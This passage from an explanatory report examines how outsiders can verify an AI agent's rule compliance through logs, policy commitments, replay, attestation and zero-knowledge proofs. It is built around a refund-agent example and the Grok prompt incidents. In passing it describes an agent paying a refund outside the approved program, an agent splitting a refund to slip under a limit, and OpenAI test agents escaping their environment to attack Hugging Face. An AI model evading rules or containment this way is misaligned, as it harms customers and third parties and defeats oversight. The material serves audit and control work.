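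Symantec also claimed that no test certificates had left its network, but Mozilla pointed out that some were already in the public logs. Outsiders could not use public logs to check other claims, such as Symantec's assurance, repeated in Opera's *Misissued certificates*, that none of the private keys had left its testing lab. Google asked for an outside audit of whether Symantec employees had ever had access to private keys, and whether the company's own audit logs were reasonably protected against tampering.

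Google also extended enforcement, announcing that from 1 June 2016 Symantec would have to log every certificate it issued and that Chrome users might see warnings for new ones that did not comply. Sleevi thought such a requirement might have exposed the problem sooner.

A public log helps only if someone checks it. Google was watching for certificates with its name on them, but Opera learned about the opera.com certificates only when someone told it, the week after Google's discovery. The 2,458 certificates issued for unregistered domains had no domain owner to look for them. That count came from Symantec's own second audit, so it too depended partly on the company that kept the records, though by then outsiders had evidence that the first count was wrong.

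A payment processor could enforce refund logging in the same way. But the processor earns fees from the retailer and may not want to reject its payments, whereas browser makers don't depend on certificate authorities for their income. Certificates are also public by design, since a website sends its certificate to every visitor, but most customers would not want their refunds in a public log.

### Storage and privacy

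A second record need not take up much space. In the 84-run test, the ledger needed 1.08 times as much data as the harness records contained. The stored version was 2.78 times their size, mainly because two harnesses rewrote their whole record at every step and the ledger kept each version. A Sello receipt is 467 bytes, so 100,000 would need about 47 megabytes. Figuera found that creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and estimated that an owner could verify 100,000 in 32 seconds. Those tests ran on a laptop with a simulated log, so the times exclude network delays.

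Privacy is a more serious problem. A ledger of everything an agent sends to its model contains every customer complaint, address and medical excuse the agent handled. The operator now has a second copy to protect, and if an outsider keeps the ledger, one more organisation has access to it. Sello reduces the exposure through encryption and hashes, but anyone can still see which service signed each receipt, and anyone with the agent's token can find all the receipts linked to it. If the owner loses the decryption key, nobody can read the old receipts.

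A checker can often manage with much less information. To find R4, she needs the date, amount and identifier of each refund, but not the customer's name or the reason for the complaint. The processor could give her a list with only those three fields. A list of hashes would reveal even less, but if two hashes differed, she would know only that the records disagreed, not whether they differed by a cent or $400.

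### Actions that nobody else sees

The comparison works only for actions that leave a trace with somebody else. Some of an agent's actions do and others don't:

| What the agent does | Who outside the operator may have a record | What that record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds a customer's card | The payment processor and the customer's bank | Whether a person approved the refund |
| Emails someone outside the firm | The recipient and their email provider | Whether the agent emailed anyone else |
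| Sends a request to a hosted AI model | The model's provider | What the harness did with the reply |
| Refuses a refund | The customer, if the agent told them | How the agent reached the decision |
| Reads a customer's file on the operator's server | Nobody | Whether it happened at all |

For a rule about which files an agent may read, the operator itself would have to set up the second writer, perhaps run by a separate team. As in Zhao's email case, this arrangement would not satisfy a regulator who doubts the whole company.

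Refunds are easier to check, unless the agent can also issue store credit or pay from another account. Zhao lists the question of whether an action bypassed every recorded path as out of reach. The retailer can limit its claim to refunds paid through the named processor, and the checker can test that narrower claim. To claim more, the retailer has to show that the agent had no other way to send money.

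## Which version of the rules was applied?

From the payment processor's list and the retailer's log, the checker knows about all four March refunds, but she can't tell which of them broke the rules until she knows which version applied to each. Nobody approved any of the four, and the limit for refunds without approval fell from $200 in version 3 to $100 in version 4 at noon on 14 March.

| Refund | Date | Amount | Under version 3 | Under version 4 | Version in force |
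|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 3 March | $80 | Allowed | Allowed | 3 |
| R2 | 10 March | $150 | Allowed | Violation | 3 |
| R3 | 15 March | $150 | Allowed | Violation | 4 |
| R4 | 20 March | $400 | Violation | Violation | 4 |

R2 and R3 are for the same amount, yet R2 complied and R3 did not. If the checker applies the current policy to the whole month, she will wrongly count R2 as a violation, and if she applies version 3, she will miss R3's violation. She could make either mistake even with a perfect record of the payments. The same problem arises whenever rules change, for instance when an AI developer revises its safety policy between models.

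### When the log has no version field

The undecidability result from Nian and colleagues applies to a missing rule version as much as to a missing amount or approval. If the retailer's log has no column for the version, and nothing else in its records shows when the rules changed, the gap affects every rule that changed during the month. Nian and colleagues propose measuring such gaps by the share of rules that a checker can decide from the organisation's records.

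If another entry shows when version 4 took effect, the checker can work out which version applied from the date of each payment. She can also test each refund against both versions. R1 passes under both and R4 fails under both, so she can decide those two without knowing which applied. She needs to know the version only for refunds above $100 and up to $200.

Definitions can also lack versions. Oswal and Cadeddu let each customer define the actions that their control system governs, and they point out that an old record naming an action doesn't show what the name meant at the time. Suppose the retailer decides in April that "refund" includes store credit. Someone reading the March log could then assume that "refund" included store credit in March too. To prevent this, they propose always creating a new version of a definition instead of editing the old one, and having each record point to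 the version that governed it.

### Name, number, hash or commitment

The retailer could identify its rule in the entry for R3 in several ways, and each leaves it free to change something different.

| How the retailer records the rule | What the checker sees | What the retailer could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Refund policy" | The text, and which version it claims to have used |
| Version number | "Refund policy, version 4" | The text it files under that number |
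| Hash of the exact text | The number and a hash | The log entry, if nobody outside holds a copy or checkpoint |
| Commitment published before use | A hash she has held since 13 March | Nothing in the committed text, but perhaps what the agent's software actually loaded |

A version number can be wrong, because whoever edits the text has to remember to change it. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change?*, tested a similar weakness in file dates. They set up an artificial research workflow in which an approval depended on a policy file, and used GNU Make, which compares files' modification times to decide which steps to repeat. In four scenarios, the policy changed but the file kept its old timestamp. Make produced a fully correct result in one of the four, where another file happened to have a newer timestamp. A method that compared the files' contents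 was correct in all four.

A hash of the policy text identifies the version that was applied, provided it covers everything that determines the decision. If the policy reads "up to the limit in the settings file", a hash of that sentence stays the same when the limit changes. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's proposed actions and returns a hash of the whole policy set with every decision.

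*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a similar system, combines two of these methods in its sample decision record. The record gives the policy as a label, "policies:v12", and the state of the surrounding system as a hash. A checker with this record could detect if the operator later supplied a different system state. For the text of version 12, she would have to rely on another protected copy or the operator's word.

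### How a commitment works

As with a checkpoint, the retailer has to send the hash of a rule to someone outside, and should do so before the rule applies. It could publish the policy instead, but it may not want customers to know which refunds it pays without checking with anyone. A commitment lets it fix the text now and reveal it later.

A plain hash would give the secret away. Suppose the policy reads "The agent may refund up to $N without approval", and a customer guesses the wording. She can try every whole number from 1 to 10,000 in a moment and see which one gives the published hash. The retailer therefore adds a long random number, *r*, and publishes

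*C* = H(*r* ‖ text),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces of data. At the audit, the retailer hands over *r* and the text, and the checker recomputes *C*. Cryptographers call such a scheme *hiding* if *C* doesn't reveal the text, and *binding* if the retailer can't find a different text that fits the same *C*.

Just as it could time-stamp two logs, the retailer could still commit to two policies and later reveal the more convenient one. To prevent this, the checker needs to see every commitment the retailer has made, and each should identify the policy and the period it covers. The committed text should include the starting time. If the checker has held *C* since 13 March and the committed text includes "from noon on 14 March", the retailer can't later claim that the change took effect on 1 April.

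The date of a commitment also matters. Liu and colleagues obtained an outside time stamp for an approval connected with their tests. They disclose that, in the main comparison, the stamp came after all the runs had finished, so it shows that the approval existed by then but not that it existed before the runs began. For a later set of eight scenarios, they obtained the stamp before running anything.

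### Written, in force and loaded

Suppose the retailer's finance director signs version 4 on 7 March and makes it effective from noon on 14 March, but the engineers don't load it into the agent's software until 16 March. On 15 March the agent pays R3 under the old limit. Although the software correctly applied the rule it had loaded, the retailer broke the policy in force that day.

The retailer can truthfully say that its agent applied the limit in its software to R3, but not that every refund followed the policy in force. An accurate entry for R3 would contain the hash of version 3, which would be evidence against the retailer. The entry should therefore come from the program that made the decision. A release calendar shows only when the engineers meant to load the new version, and if they update ten servers over an afternoon, two customers could be given different limits in the same minute.

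A rule may also run before it is in force. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues allow for a "shadow mode", in which a new rule runs without controlling anything, so that staff can see what it would have decided. If the retailer tested version 4 this way on 10 March, its log might contain a refusal of R2 under version 4. Unless the entry is marked as a trial, a reader could think the agent ignored a real refusal.

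Laws can also be adopted before they apply. For another part of their study, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues wrote 150 test cases based on EU and Austrian rules as they stood on 17 August 2026. Some cases concern duties for high-risk AI systems that were in the legal texts on that date but apply only from 2 December 2027. The researchers recorded both dates so that a system would not lose marks for failing to enforce a duty that did not yet apply.

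*Quipu* (Brown, 2026), a database for facts that AI agents write, handles such dates by keeping two times for each rule. The "valid time" is the period in which the rule holds, and the "transaction time" is the moment when the database recorded it. Some existing databases keep both times for ordinary data, but Brown argues that they usually keep only the latest version of the rules.

In the refund example, the retailer might record on 13 March that version 4 starts on the 14th, and then change the start to 1 April when the audit begins. A database that stores both effective and transaction times would keep the original entry and show that the change came later. The checker could look up which version applied on 15 March according to the records made by that day, and compare it with what the retailer says now. She would still need an outside checkpoint to rule out that someone had rewritten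 the transaction times.

### What a record must hold for replay

Once the checker has the right rule, she can test a decision by replay, which means applying the recorded rule to the recorded inputs and seeing whether the same decision follows. Fatmi writes the decision as a function of three things, the action *A*, the policy *P* and the state of the system *S*:

(*A*, *P*, *S*) → *d*.

In his example, an agent asks to send an email and the software defers the decision to a person. A replay with the same three inputs defers it again. A replay with a stricter policy denies the email, but so does one with the same policy and a changed state, so the right rule text isn't enough on its own to reproduce the decision.

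For the refund agent, a full replay needs the following:

| What the record must hold | Why the checker needs it |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The amount, currency, recipient and any approval, as they stood when the software decided |
| Rule text | The exact wording or code, including any settings it refers to |
| Time | Noon in London and noon in New York are hours apart, so a refund on 14 March could fall under either version |
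| Data | A €95 refund is under $100 at a rate of $1.04 to the euro, and over it at $1.08 |
| Tool versions | An update to the program that reads orders or applies the rule may change the result |
| Model version, settings and output | The model may have supplied a fact that the rule depends on, such as whether the goods were damaged |

Changing the software can change the results even when the inputs stay the same. Liu and colleagues used two versions of a program to interpret the same 312 research records, and the results differed for 11 of them. In six, the program extracted a different number, and in four, it changed whether a number was available at all. The records came from one archive of one research workflow, so the rate may be quite different elsewhere. But an auditor who replays last year's decisions with this year's software should expect a few results to differ for reasons unrelated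 to misconduct.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues set similar conditions in *VeriWeave Govern*. They state that a replay returns the same decision, reasons and matching rules if it uses the same request, policy set, evidence processing, threshold for accepting evidence and treatment of time. The result is repeatable because fixed code makes the final decision. A language model may propose a refund but has no part in approving it.

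If a model supplies a fact that the rule depends on, the record should include the model's version and its answer. The checker can then apply the rule to that answer without running the model again, which may be impossible if the provider has retired it. This tests whether the retailer applied its rule correctly to the answer, but she would have to judge separately whether the answer was right.

Some replays reproduce a decision without checking whether the policies were applied correctly. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, proposes a record of each decision that would include the policy versions and the circumstances at the time. His prototype doesn't record the circumstances, and it includes a policy's version only in the message that explains a violation. He still reproduced 10 of 10 choices from the records alone, by selecting the highest-ranked option that the record marked as having passed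 the policies. The replay didn't test the options against the policies again, so if the software had used the wrong limit when it marked an option as passed, the replay would have reproduced the mistake.

### Fifty approvals under two rules

Brown tested replay across a rule change. In his test, a script sends writes to *Quipu* from three simulated writers, with no language model involved. The database checks each write against its policies and saves a signed verdict. Partway through, the script amends a policy about the labels that data must carry. At the end, the test replays all 56 recorded decisions (50 approvals and six refusals).

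All 50 approvals were reproduced when the decisions were replayed with the rule and data in force at the time, but all 50 failed under the amended rule. A check against a database that kept only the latest rules would therefore have found 50 violations where there were none. In Brown's terms, replaying a decision under the old rule shows whether the system decided wrongly or the specification changed.

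Brown's test shows that the database retained enough to apply the old rule after the new one had replaced it. He has published the code and data, and repeated runs produce identical files, so others can check the result. The score of 50 out of 50 doesn't estimate how often a rule change reverses old decisions, because Brown wrote the database, the policies and the amendment, and every approval came before an amendment that none of them could satisfy. The 11 changes in Liu and colleagues' 312 records are closer to what an organisation might see, though they come from a change of software, not policy.

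The test could confirm which rules were in force for all six refusals, but not whether each refusal was correct, because *Quipu* keeps the verdict on a refused write and discards the data that the writer tried to add. A refund log could have the same gap. If the agent turns down a customer and the log keeps only "refused under version 4", nobody can later check whether the customer had asked for $90 or $900.

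Brown also replayed five decisions from a real program, a guard that stops an AI agent from making edits that affect too much of a codebase. The audit reported two violations because the guard had enforced a limit that was in its local settings but not in the official list of policies. The guard may well have been right to block those edits, but anyone who read only the official list would not have known the limit existed.

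### Grok's system prompt

A chatbot's rules may be in its system prompt, the instructions that the operator's software gives the language model before it answers a user. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to its replies on X, even when users had asked about something else.

xAI blamed a change to the prompt. Its statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, gives the time of the change as about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to xAI, it was unauthorised, broke the company's internal policies and circumvented its normal review. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation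 for an incident in February.

xAI did not publish the wording of the change or name the person who made it. The explanation may be entirely accurate, but outsiders had only xAI's word for what the approved prompt contained, what replaced it and when. They could see Grok's strange replies for themselves, which showed that something had gone wrong but not which instruction had caused it.

xAI also promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where developers share code and its history of changes. By November 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), the collection covered Grok 3, Grok 4 and the bot on X, among others. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published nothing comparable for the systems that the institute assessed. Future of Life Institute's July edition had found the same of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so xAI was more open than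 several of its rivals.

The arrangement failed its first serious test within two months. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports, citing xAI, that a software update on 7 July put instructions the company had already retired back into use on X for 16 hours. During that time Grok posted antisemitic remarks.

xAI then listed the lines it held responsible. One of them, which the blogger Willison (2025) reproduces, told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison notes that the line doesn't appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and he recommended that it update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Anyone who had consulted GitHub during those 16 hours to see how xAI was instructing Grok would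 have missed a line that xAI itself later blamed.

### What could an outsider confirm from the published text?

She could confirm that xAI had published a certain text, and see how it differed from the one before. For example, soon after the July incident, xAI found that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, the model sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said. xAI changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on its independent analysis, and Willison could link to the exact edit. Outsiders could read the new instruction and test whether Grok's answers improved.

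xAI still controls the history on GitHub and can rewrite it, and the date on each change comes from the computer of whoever made it. xAI's list of projects shows 358 copies of the prompts under other accounts, which serve the same purpose as checkpoints held by outsiders, at least for the versions they contain. Outsiders learn less when a release has no history. xAI included the system prompt when it released the code of Grok Build, its coding tool, but Willison found that the release was a single upload with no earlier versions.

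She couldn't confirm that the published text was all the model received. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* describes the published files as templates, which are texts with gaps that software fills in before use. The public files don't show what went into those gaps, which could be the user's details or extra instructions. The Future of Life Institute's July edition mentions another developer whose published prompt left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

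Asking the chatbot for its instructions doesn't reliably show which ones were applied either. One user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, would not show its prompt, though Willison later added that this might have been a display fault. In another attempt, the model did produce a prompt, but Willison thought it might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching the web. If so, the output was only a copy of the published text and didn't confirm which prompt was in use.

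Above all, she couldn't confirm that xAI was using the published prompt. Publication would probably not have exposed the unauthorised change of 14 May, because whoever bypassed xAI's review would have had no reason to update GitHub. xAI could attach a hash of the current prompt to every reply so that users could notice a mismatch, but xAI's own software would compute the hash, so users would still have to trust that software. Showing that the system ran the committed prompt requires a proof about the computation itself.

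### Where replay stops

Suppose the retailer's $100 limit exists only as a sentence in the agent's prompt. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt and the same complaint could lead to a $150 refund in one run and a request for approval in the next. If the checker reruns the case and the agent asks for approval, the record of R3 could still be true.

More reruns help only a little. If the agent would pay the $150 in one run out of ten, there is about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that it won't pay it in any of 20 reruns. She can decide whether R3 complied without the model, by comparing the amount with the limit and looking for an approval. Rerunning the model instead helps her estimate how likely the agent was to disobey its instructions.

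Fixed code avoids the randomness, but a consistent decision can still be poor. In the test based on EU and Austrian rules, two people independently judged whether each of the 150 proposed actions should be allowed, denied or sent for review. They agreed on every case, which suggests the cases were fairly clear. *VeriWeave Govern* gave a different answer in 30 cases, each time sending an action for review that both people would have allowed. A replay would reproduce all 30 answers. The language model Gemma 4 31B, which the system's design would keep out of the final decision, matched the two people in 146 cases. Neither system allowed anything that the people would have stopped.

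Rules that need judgement are even harder to check. Fatmi excludes questions of meaning and intent from *Faramesh* because answering them would undermine its guarantee that the same inputs always lead to the same decision. Suppose version 4 had let the agent exceed $100 for customers who had suffered "serious inconvenience". Even if the checker held a commitment to those words, confirmed that they were in force on 15 March and had every message that led to R3, she and the retailer could still disagree about whether a parcel arriving four days late was a serious inconvenience.

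## Can the computation itself be proved?

Suppose the checker has the committed text of version 4 and the true inputs for R3. She can work out what the retailer's software should have done on 15 March, but she can't tell whether it was running version 4. Readers of Grok's published prompts were in the same position. To find out more, she can rerun the program, rely on hardware that reports which software a machine has loaded, or ask the retailer for a mathematical proof that the program produced the result.

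### Running the program again

Re-execution is replay that the auditor carries out on her own computer. For R3 it would go like this:

1. The retailer gives her the program for version 4, and she checks it against the commitment she has held since 13 March.
2. She gets the amount from the payment processor and looks for an approval in the system that records them.
3. She runs the program on those inputs, with the same versions of any other software it uses.
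4. She compares the result with what the agent did.

The program returns "needs approval" but the agent paid, so R3 broke the rule.

In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes a system that would make this kind of check easy. The agent can't carry out high-risk actions by itself. It first has to collect signed statements from independent sources, each tied to that request and valid for a limited time. A central hub then applies a fixed rule to them. To release new software, for example, the agent might need proof that the tests passed and that at least two people approved the change. Anyone with the log and the sources' public keys can check the signatures and apply the rule again. Collecting the statements takes time, so Salfeld-Nebgen recommends the system only for high-stakes actions.

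A matching result doesn't prove that the retailer's software ran version 4 at the time, since another program could have reached the same answer. Often this doesn't matter, because an $80 refund is within a $100 limit whichever program approved it. It matters when the policy covers how decisions are made, for instance if the retailer has promised that an approved model will assess every complaint.

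### When the program is a language model

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input. One cause is the random choice of words, which an operator can turn off. Answers may still vary because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. For example, adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number may give 0, but subtracting the huge number from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server that handles many users' requests together may add numbers in a different order when it is busy. The effect is tiny, but it can change which word the model picks, and that word influences the rest of the answer.

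In a test described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the company's researchers gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times with the random choice turned off and got 80 different answers. They then changed the software so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the order of the arithmetic, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

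An auditor can therefore repeat a model's answer exactly, but only if the operator used software of this kind to produce it. She also needs the inputs, the settings and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Many operators pay another company to run the model, and that company usually keeps the weights secret, so the auditor depends on it to run the model for her.

There may be ways around the secrecy. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* that Google DeepMind tested one of its Gemini models behind a cryptographic barrier meant to protect the confidential test questions and the model's weights. However, this was a new test and did not repeat an old decision.

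### How remote attestation works

With remote attestation, the checker doesn't repeat the computation. She gets a signed report on the software that the machine has loaded. The details vary between manufacturers, but the basic steps are these:

1. The manufacturer builds a private key into the chip, in a way that should prevent the machine's owner from extracting it.
2. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of each piece of software. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
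3. The checker sends the machine a new random number. The chip signs this number together with the measurements, so the operator can't reuse an old report.
4. She verifies the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with the hashes of the software she expects.

A measurement only identifies the software. If the retailer's server reports the right hash for version 4, somebody still has to read version 4 and confirm that it enforces a $100 limit.

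If xAI's servers had included Grok's system prompt in their measurements, users could have compared it with the published text. But xAI could still have sent some requests to other servers, unless the user's device rejected those servers.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's devices do refuse. In 2024 the company introduced Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers for AI requests that need a larger model than a phone can run. The model has to read a request to answer it, so the request can't stay encrypted throughout. Apple promised instead that the servers would use people's data only to answer their requests, and would then delete it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how a device checks a server before sending it anything:

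1. Apple publishes the measurements of all the servers' software in an append-only public log.
2. The server's hardware attests to the software it is running.
3. The device looks for matching measurements in the log.
4. If it finds them, it encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it. If it doesn't, it won't send the request to that server.

Apple also publishes the software so that outside researchers can examine it and confirm that it matches the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced tools and documentation to help them do this. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish each version after logging it. During that time, a phone may send data to software that nobody outside Apple has been able to inspect. But the log already contains the software's measurements, so researchers could tell if Apple later published an altered version.

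Users still have to trust Apple for a lot, because it designs the original servers' chips and writes both their software and the phone software that checks the servers. But an observer from another organisation monitors the checks on new servers when they reach the data centre. An independent auditor also examines Apple's controls over how it sets up and protects the servers, but gives no assurance about the AI services themselves. Apple publishes the auditor's reports every quarter, and the latest one listed in July 2026 covers the year to 30 April.

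The system also keeps little evidence of what happened to any one request. Apple left out general-purpose logging to protect privacy, and the servers delete each request once they have answered it. A user can have good reason to believe that approved software handled her request, but if she later disputes the answer, Apple's servers will have no copy of the exchange. A retailer that ran its refund agent this way would need another record to show that R3 took place.

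### Private computing on other companies' servers

In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a new append-only ledger that lists all the Google hardware in use. It also says that, for parts that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation now depends on at least two independent manufacturers, so one dishonest or careless manufacturer shouldn't be enough to fake it. Google Cloud adds that the two companies developed open-source software for the underlying machines, so outsiders can inspect the code. Apple still has to approve all the software before its devices will trust it. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer and promised an updated security guide later in the year.

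Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute. At first, outsiders had to rely mainly on an audit. In its first technical brief, from November 2025, Google said that an external auditor had validated the design, and left deeper independent verification for later. Ten consultants spent a total of 100 person-days on the review, according to NCC Group's *Public Report Google Private AI Compute Review*. In September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026), Google published a tamper-proof public record of the server software and said that devices would be able to check the software before sending personal data. This is an improvement for users because a device can check the server it is about to use, rather than relying on an audit of the system as it was when the auditors examined it.

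Attestation can also restrict what an organisation does with data it has collected. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system in which people's devices upload encrypted data with a list of permitted processing steps. A separate service holds the decryption keys and releases them only to those steps. The devices can verify that this service is running the expected open-source code, which is listed in a public log.

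Attestation depends on hardware and start-up software, which can have flaws. Apple paid a researcher $150,000 for finding one in Private Cloud Compute, according to Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026).

### Omega: attestation for agents

An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its prompt, its tools and sometimes other agents, and these may all come from different companies. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, present Omega, a system that runs agents on rented servers while protecting them from the company that owns the servers. If the retailer used it for refunds, it would work roughly as follows:

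1. The retailer registers the agent's software and its refund policy.
2. Omega measures the components that influence the agent, including its model and prompt, and combines the hashes into one attested identity.
3. When the agent tries to pay a refund, a separate program checks the request against the policy. The hardware prevents the agent from altering this program.
4. Omega allows or blocks the refund. It records the action in a tamper-evident log, together with the agent's identity, the input and the policy.

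Omega would have blocked R3 if the retailer had registered version 4 by then. The log is also better evidence than one from an ordinary agent harness, because neither the agent nor the server company can change it without detection.

Omega runs many agents in a single protected virtual machine and uses the hardware to keep them apart. Giving each agent its own protected virtual machine would be simpler, but Bodea and colleagues found that one takes about 18 seconds to start. Omega's designers say it runs about as fast as an unprotected system. They assume that the hardware works correctly and that a component behaves as expected once Omega has measured it. The design doesn't defend against physical attacks or side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signals such as timing.

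Omega mainly protects the retailer from the company that rents it the servers. An outsider who doubts the retailer would still have to check which policy it registered and whether it had any other system that could pay refunds.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and procedural regularity

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For example, the retailer could prove to a customer that its policy required a decision while keeping the policy secret.

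*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues, 2017) proposed using these proofs for official decisions. A tax authority doesn't want to publish its rules for choosing whom to audit, because people could then arrange their affairs to avoid an audit. But taxpayers want to know that the authority hasn't singled them out. The paper's goal is procedural regularity, meaning that the authority decides every case by the same rule, which it announced or fixed in advance.

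Applied to refunds, their protocol has five steps:

1. Before the policy takes effect, the retailer writes it as a program *P* and publishes a commitment to it, *C* = H(*r* ‖ *P*).
2. For each request, it commits to the inputs *x*, such as the amount and any approval, with *X* = H(*s* ‖ *x*). Here *s* is another random number.
3. It announces the decision, *y*.
4. It publishes a proof that it knows values of *P*, *r*, *x* and *s* that fit *C* and *X*, and that *P*(*x*) = *y*.
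5. The customer verifies the proof. The retailer also gives her *x* and *s*, so that she can confirm it used the right facts about her.

Each customer's proof refers to the same *C*, so the retailer can't secretly apply a stricter rule to one customer. This works only if all customers have seen the same *C*, which a public log can ensure. If a dispute reaches court, a judge can order the retailer to reveal *P*.

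The retailer could not produce a valid proof that version 4 allowed R3 on the true facts. It could enter the amount as $90 and prove that version 4 allowed R3 for that amount, but anyone who knew the true amount, such as the customer or the payment processor, could check *x* and see that the figure was false.

Some decisions, such as visa lotteries and random tax audits, involve chance. Kroll and colleagues want people to be able to verify the draw as well. The authority can commit to a secret number and then combine it with one that someone generates in public after the commitment, so that neither side can choose the outcome.

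### How can a proof hide the rule?

Software first turns the program into a long list of equations. Suppose *a* stands for approval, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The equation *a*(1 − *a*) = 0 holds only if *a* is 0 or 1. Other equations express the limit and the decision. If the retailer gets any step of the calculation wrong, at least one equation fails.

Checking every equation would be slow and would reveal the private values. Many proof systems therefore combine the equations into polynomials, which are expressions such as 3*z*² + 2*z* + 1. The calculation is correct only if two of these polynomials are identical. Two different polynomials of degree *d* have the same value at no more than *d* points. So the retailer commits to its polynomials, and the checker tests them at one random point. If the degree is a million and there are 2¹²⁸ points to choose from, a false calculation passes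 with a probability of at most 10⁶/2¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³³. The retailer mixes in random numbers so that the values at that point reveal nothing about the rest.

The checker has to trust the mathematics and the software that verifies the proof. She also has to trust that whoever translated the program into equations did so correctly, because a proof about the wrong equations will still verify. Some systems also need a secret number during setup, and anyone who keeps a copy of it can forge proofs.

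### The cost of proving a model's answer

A refund rule involves only a few comparisons, and a modern system can usually prove a computation that small in seconds or less. A language model does billions of calculations for each word. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved one complete run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, and was over 100 times faster than two earlier systems.

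Proving times are falling quickly, so figures from 2025 may already be too high for the best systems. But at 15 minutes per proof, a retailer with 1,000 refunds a day would need 250 hours of machine time a day, or about eleven machines running constantly. That assumes one model run per refund, and an agent normally needs several.

Once the retailer has committed to the model, the inputs and the answers, it can save computation by waiting to produce a proof until somebody disputes a decision. It can also use a less computationally demanding method for the model and produce proofs only for the rule. When a decision depends on a calculation, such as a drug dose, the hub that Salfeld-Nebgen proposes accepts either a zero-knowledge proof or an attestation from protected hardware. In both cases, it compares the code with the hash of an audited version.

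| Method | What it proves | Whom or what the checker must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | The program gives this result for these inputs | The sources of the inputs, and the model's provider if she can't run the model herself | Similar to the original run, plus the work of obtaining the program and data |
| Remote attestation | The machine had loaded this software when it signed the report | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever examined the software | Little extra computing, but special hardware and continuing inspection |
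| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed program gave this result for the committed inputs | The cryptography, the translation into equations and, in some systems, the people who set it up | Low for a simple rule, but minutes of computing for one run of a large model in 2024 |

For most structural rules, re-execution is the sensible choice if the retailer is willing to show the auditor its policy. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the extra work when the retailer has a good reason to keep the policy or the data secret. Attestation is the most practical of the three for large models today, provided the checker trusts the hardware.

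### What a correct computation leaves open

None of these methods can show whether the inputs were true. If the retailer's software records R3 as $90 and nobody checks that figure, version 4 will allow the refund under all three methods. Salfeld-Nebgen adds that even a true statement may become false between the check and the action, for example if a doctor loses her licence. The time limits on his signed statements make this less likely but don't rule it out.

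R4 is also a problem for all three methods. The agent paid it without running the approved program, so there was no run to repeat or prove.

An agent can also get around a rule without breaking it. Under version 4, it needs approval for a $400 refund, but it could refund the customer $100 four times. Each refund would pass, and the retailer could prove that it had. To prevent this, the rule would have to limit the total, and the program would need a complete record of earlier refunds to calculate it.

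The rule itself may also be bad. If version 4 told the agent to refuse anyone who complained in Spanish, the retailer could satisfy procedural regularity by proving that it had applied that rule to every customer. The proofs would help to conceal the discrimination, because they would keep the text of the rule secret. To discover it, someone with the authority to demand the text would have to read the rule.

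## What can outside reviewers establish from an AI developer's records?

An AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic writes its own safety policy, runs most of its own tests, stores the results and reports on whether it complied. In a third-party compliance review, an outsider checks that report. The reviewer faces the same difficulties as the checker with the refund log, and the records may also run to millions of words and concern a model that nobody outside the company can use.

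A break-in in July 2026 shows how much an outside reviewer can find out. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI then asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what the agents had done. The two organisations were investigating an incident rather than reviewing compliance, but they had to work from the same kinds of record. Unusually, Hugging Face also had its own records.

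### Which rules were in force?

Developers revise their safety policies. Anthropic, for example, adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. A claim that Anthropic followed the policy from January to March 2026 therefore covers two versions, and a reviewer needs to know which one applied to each decision, as the checker did for R2 and R3.

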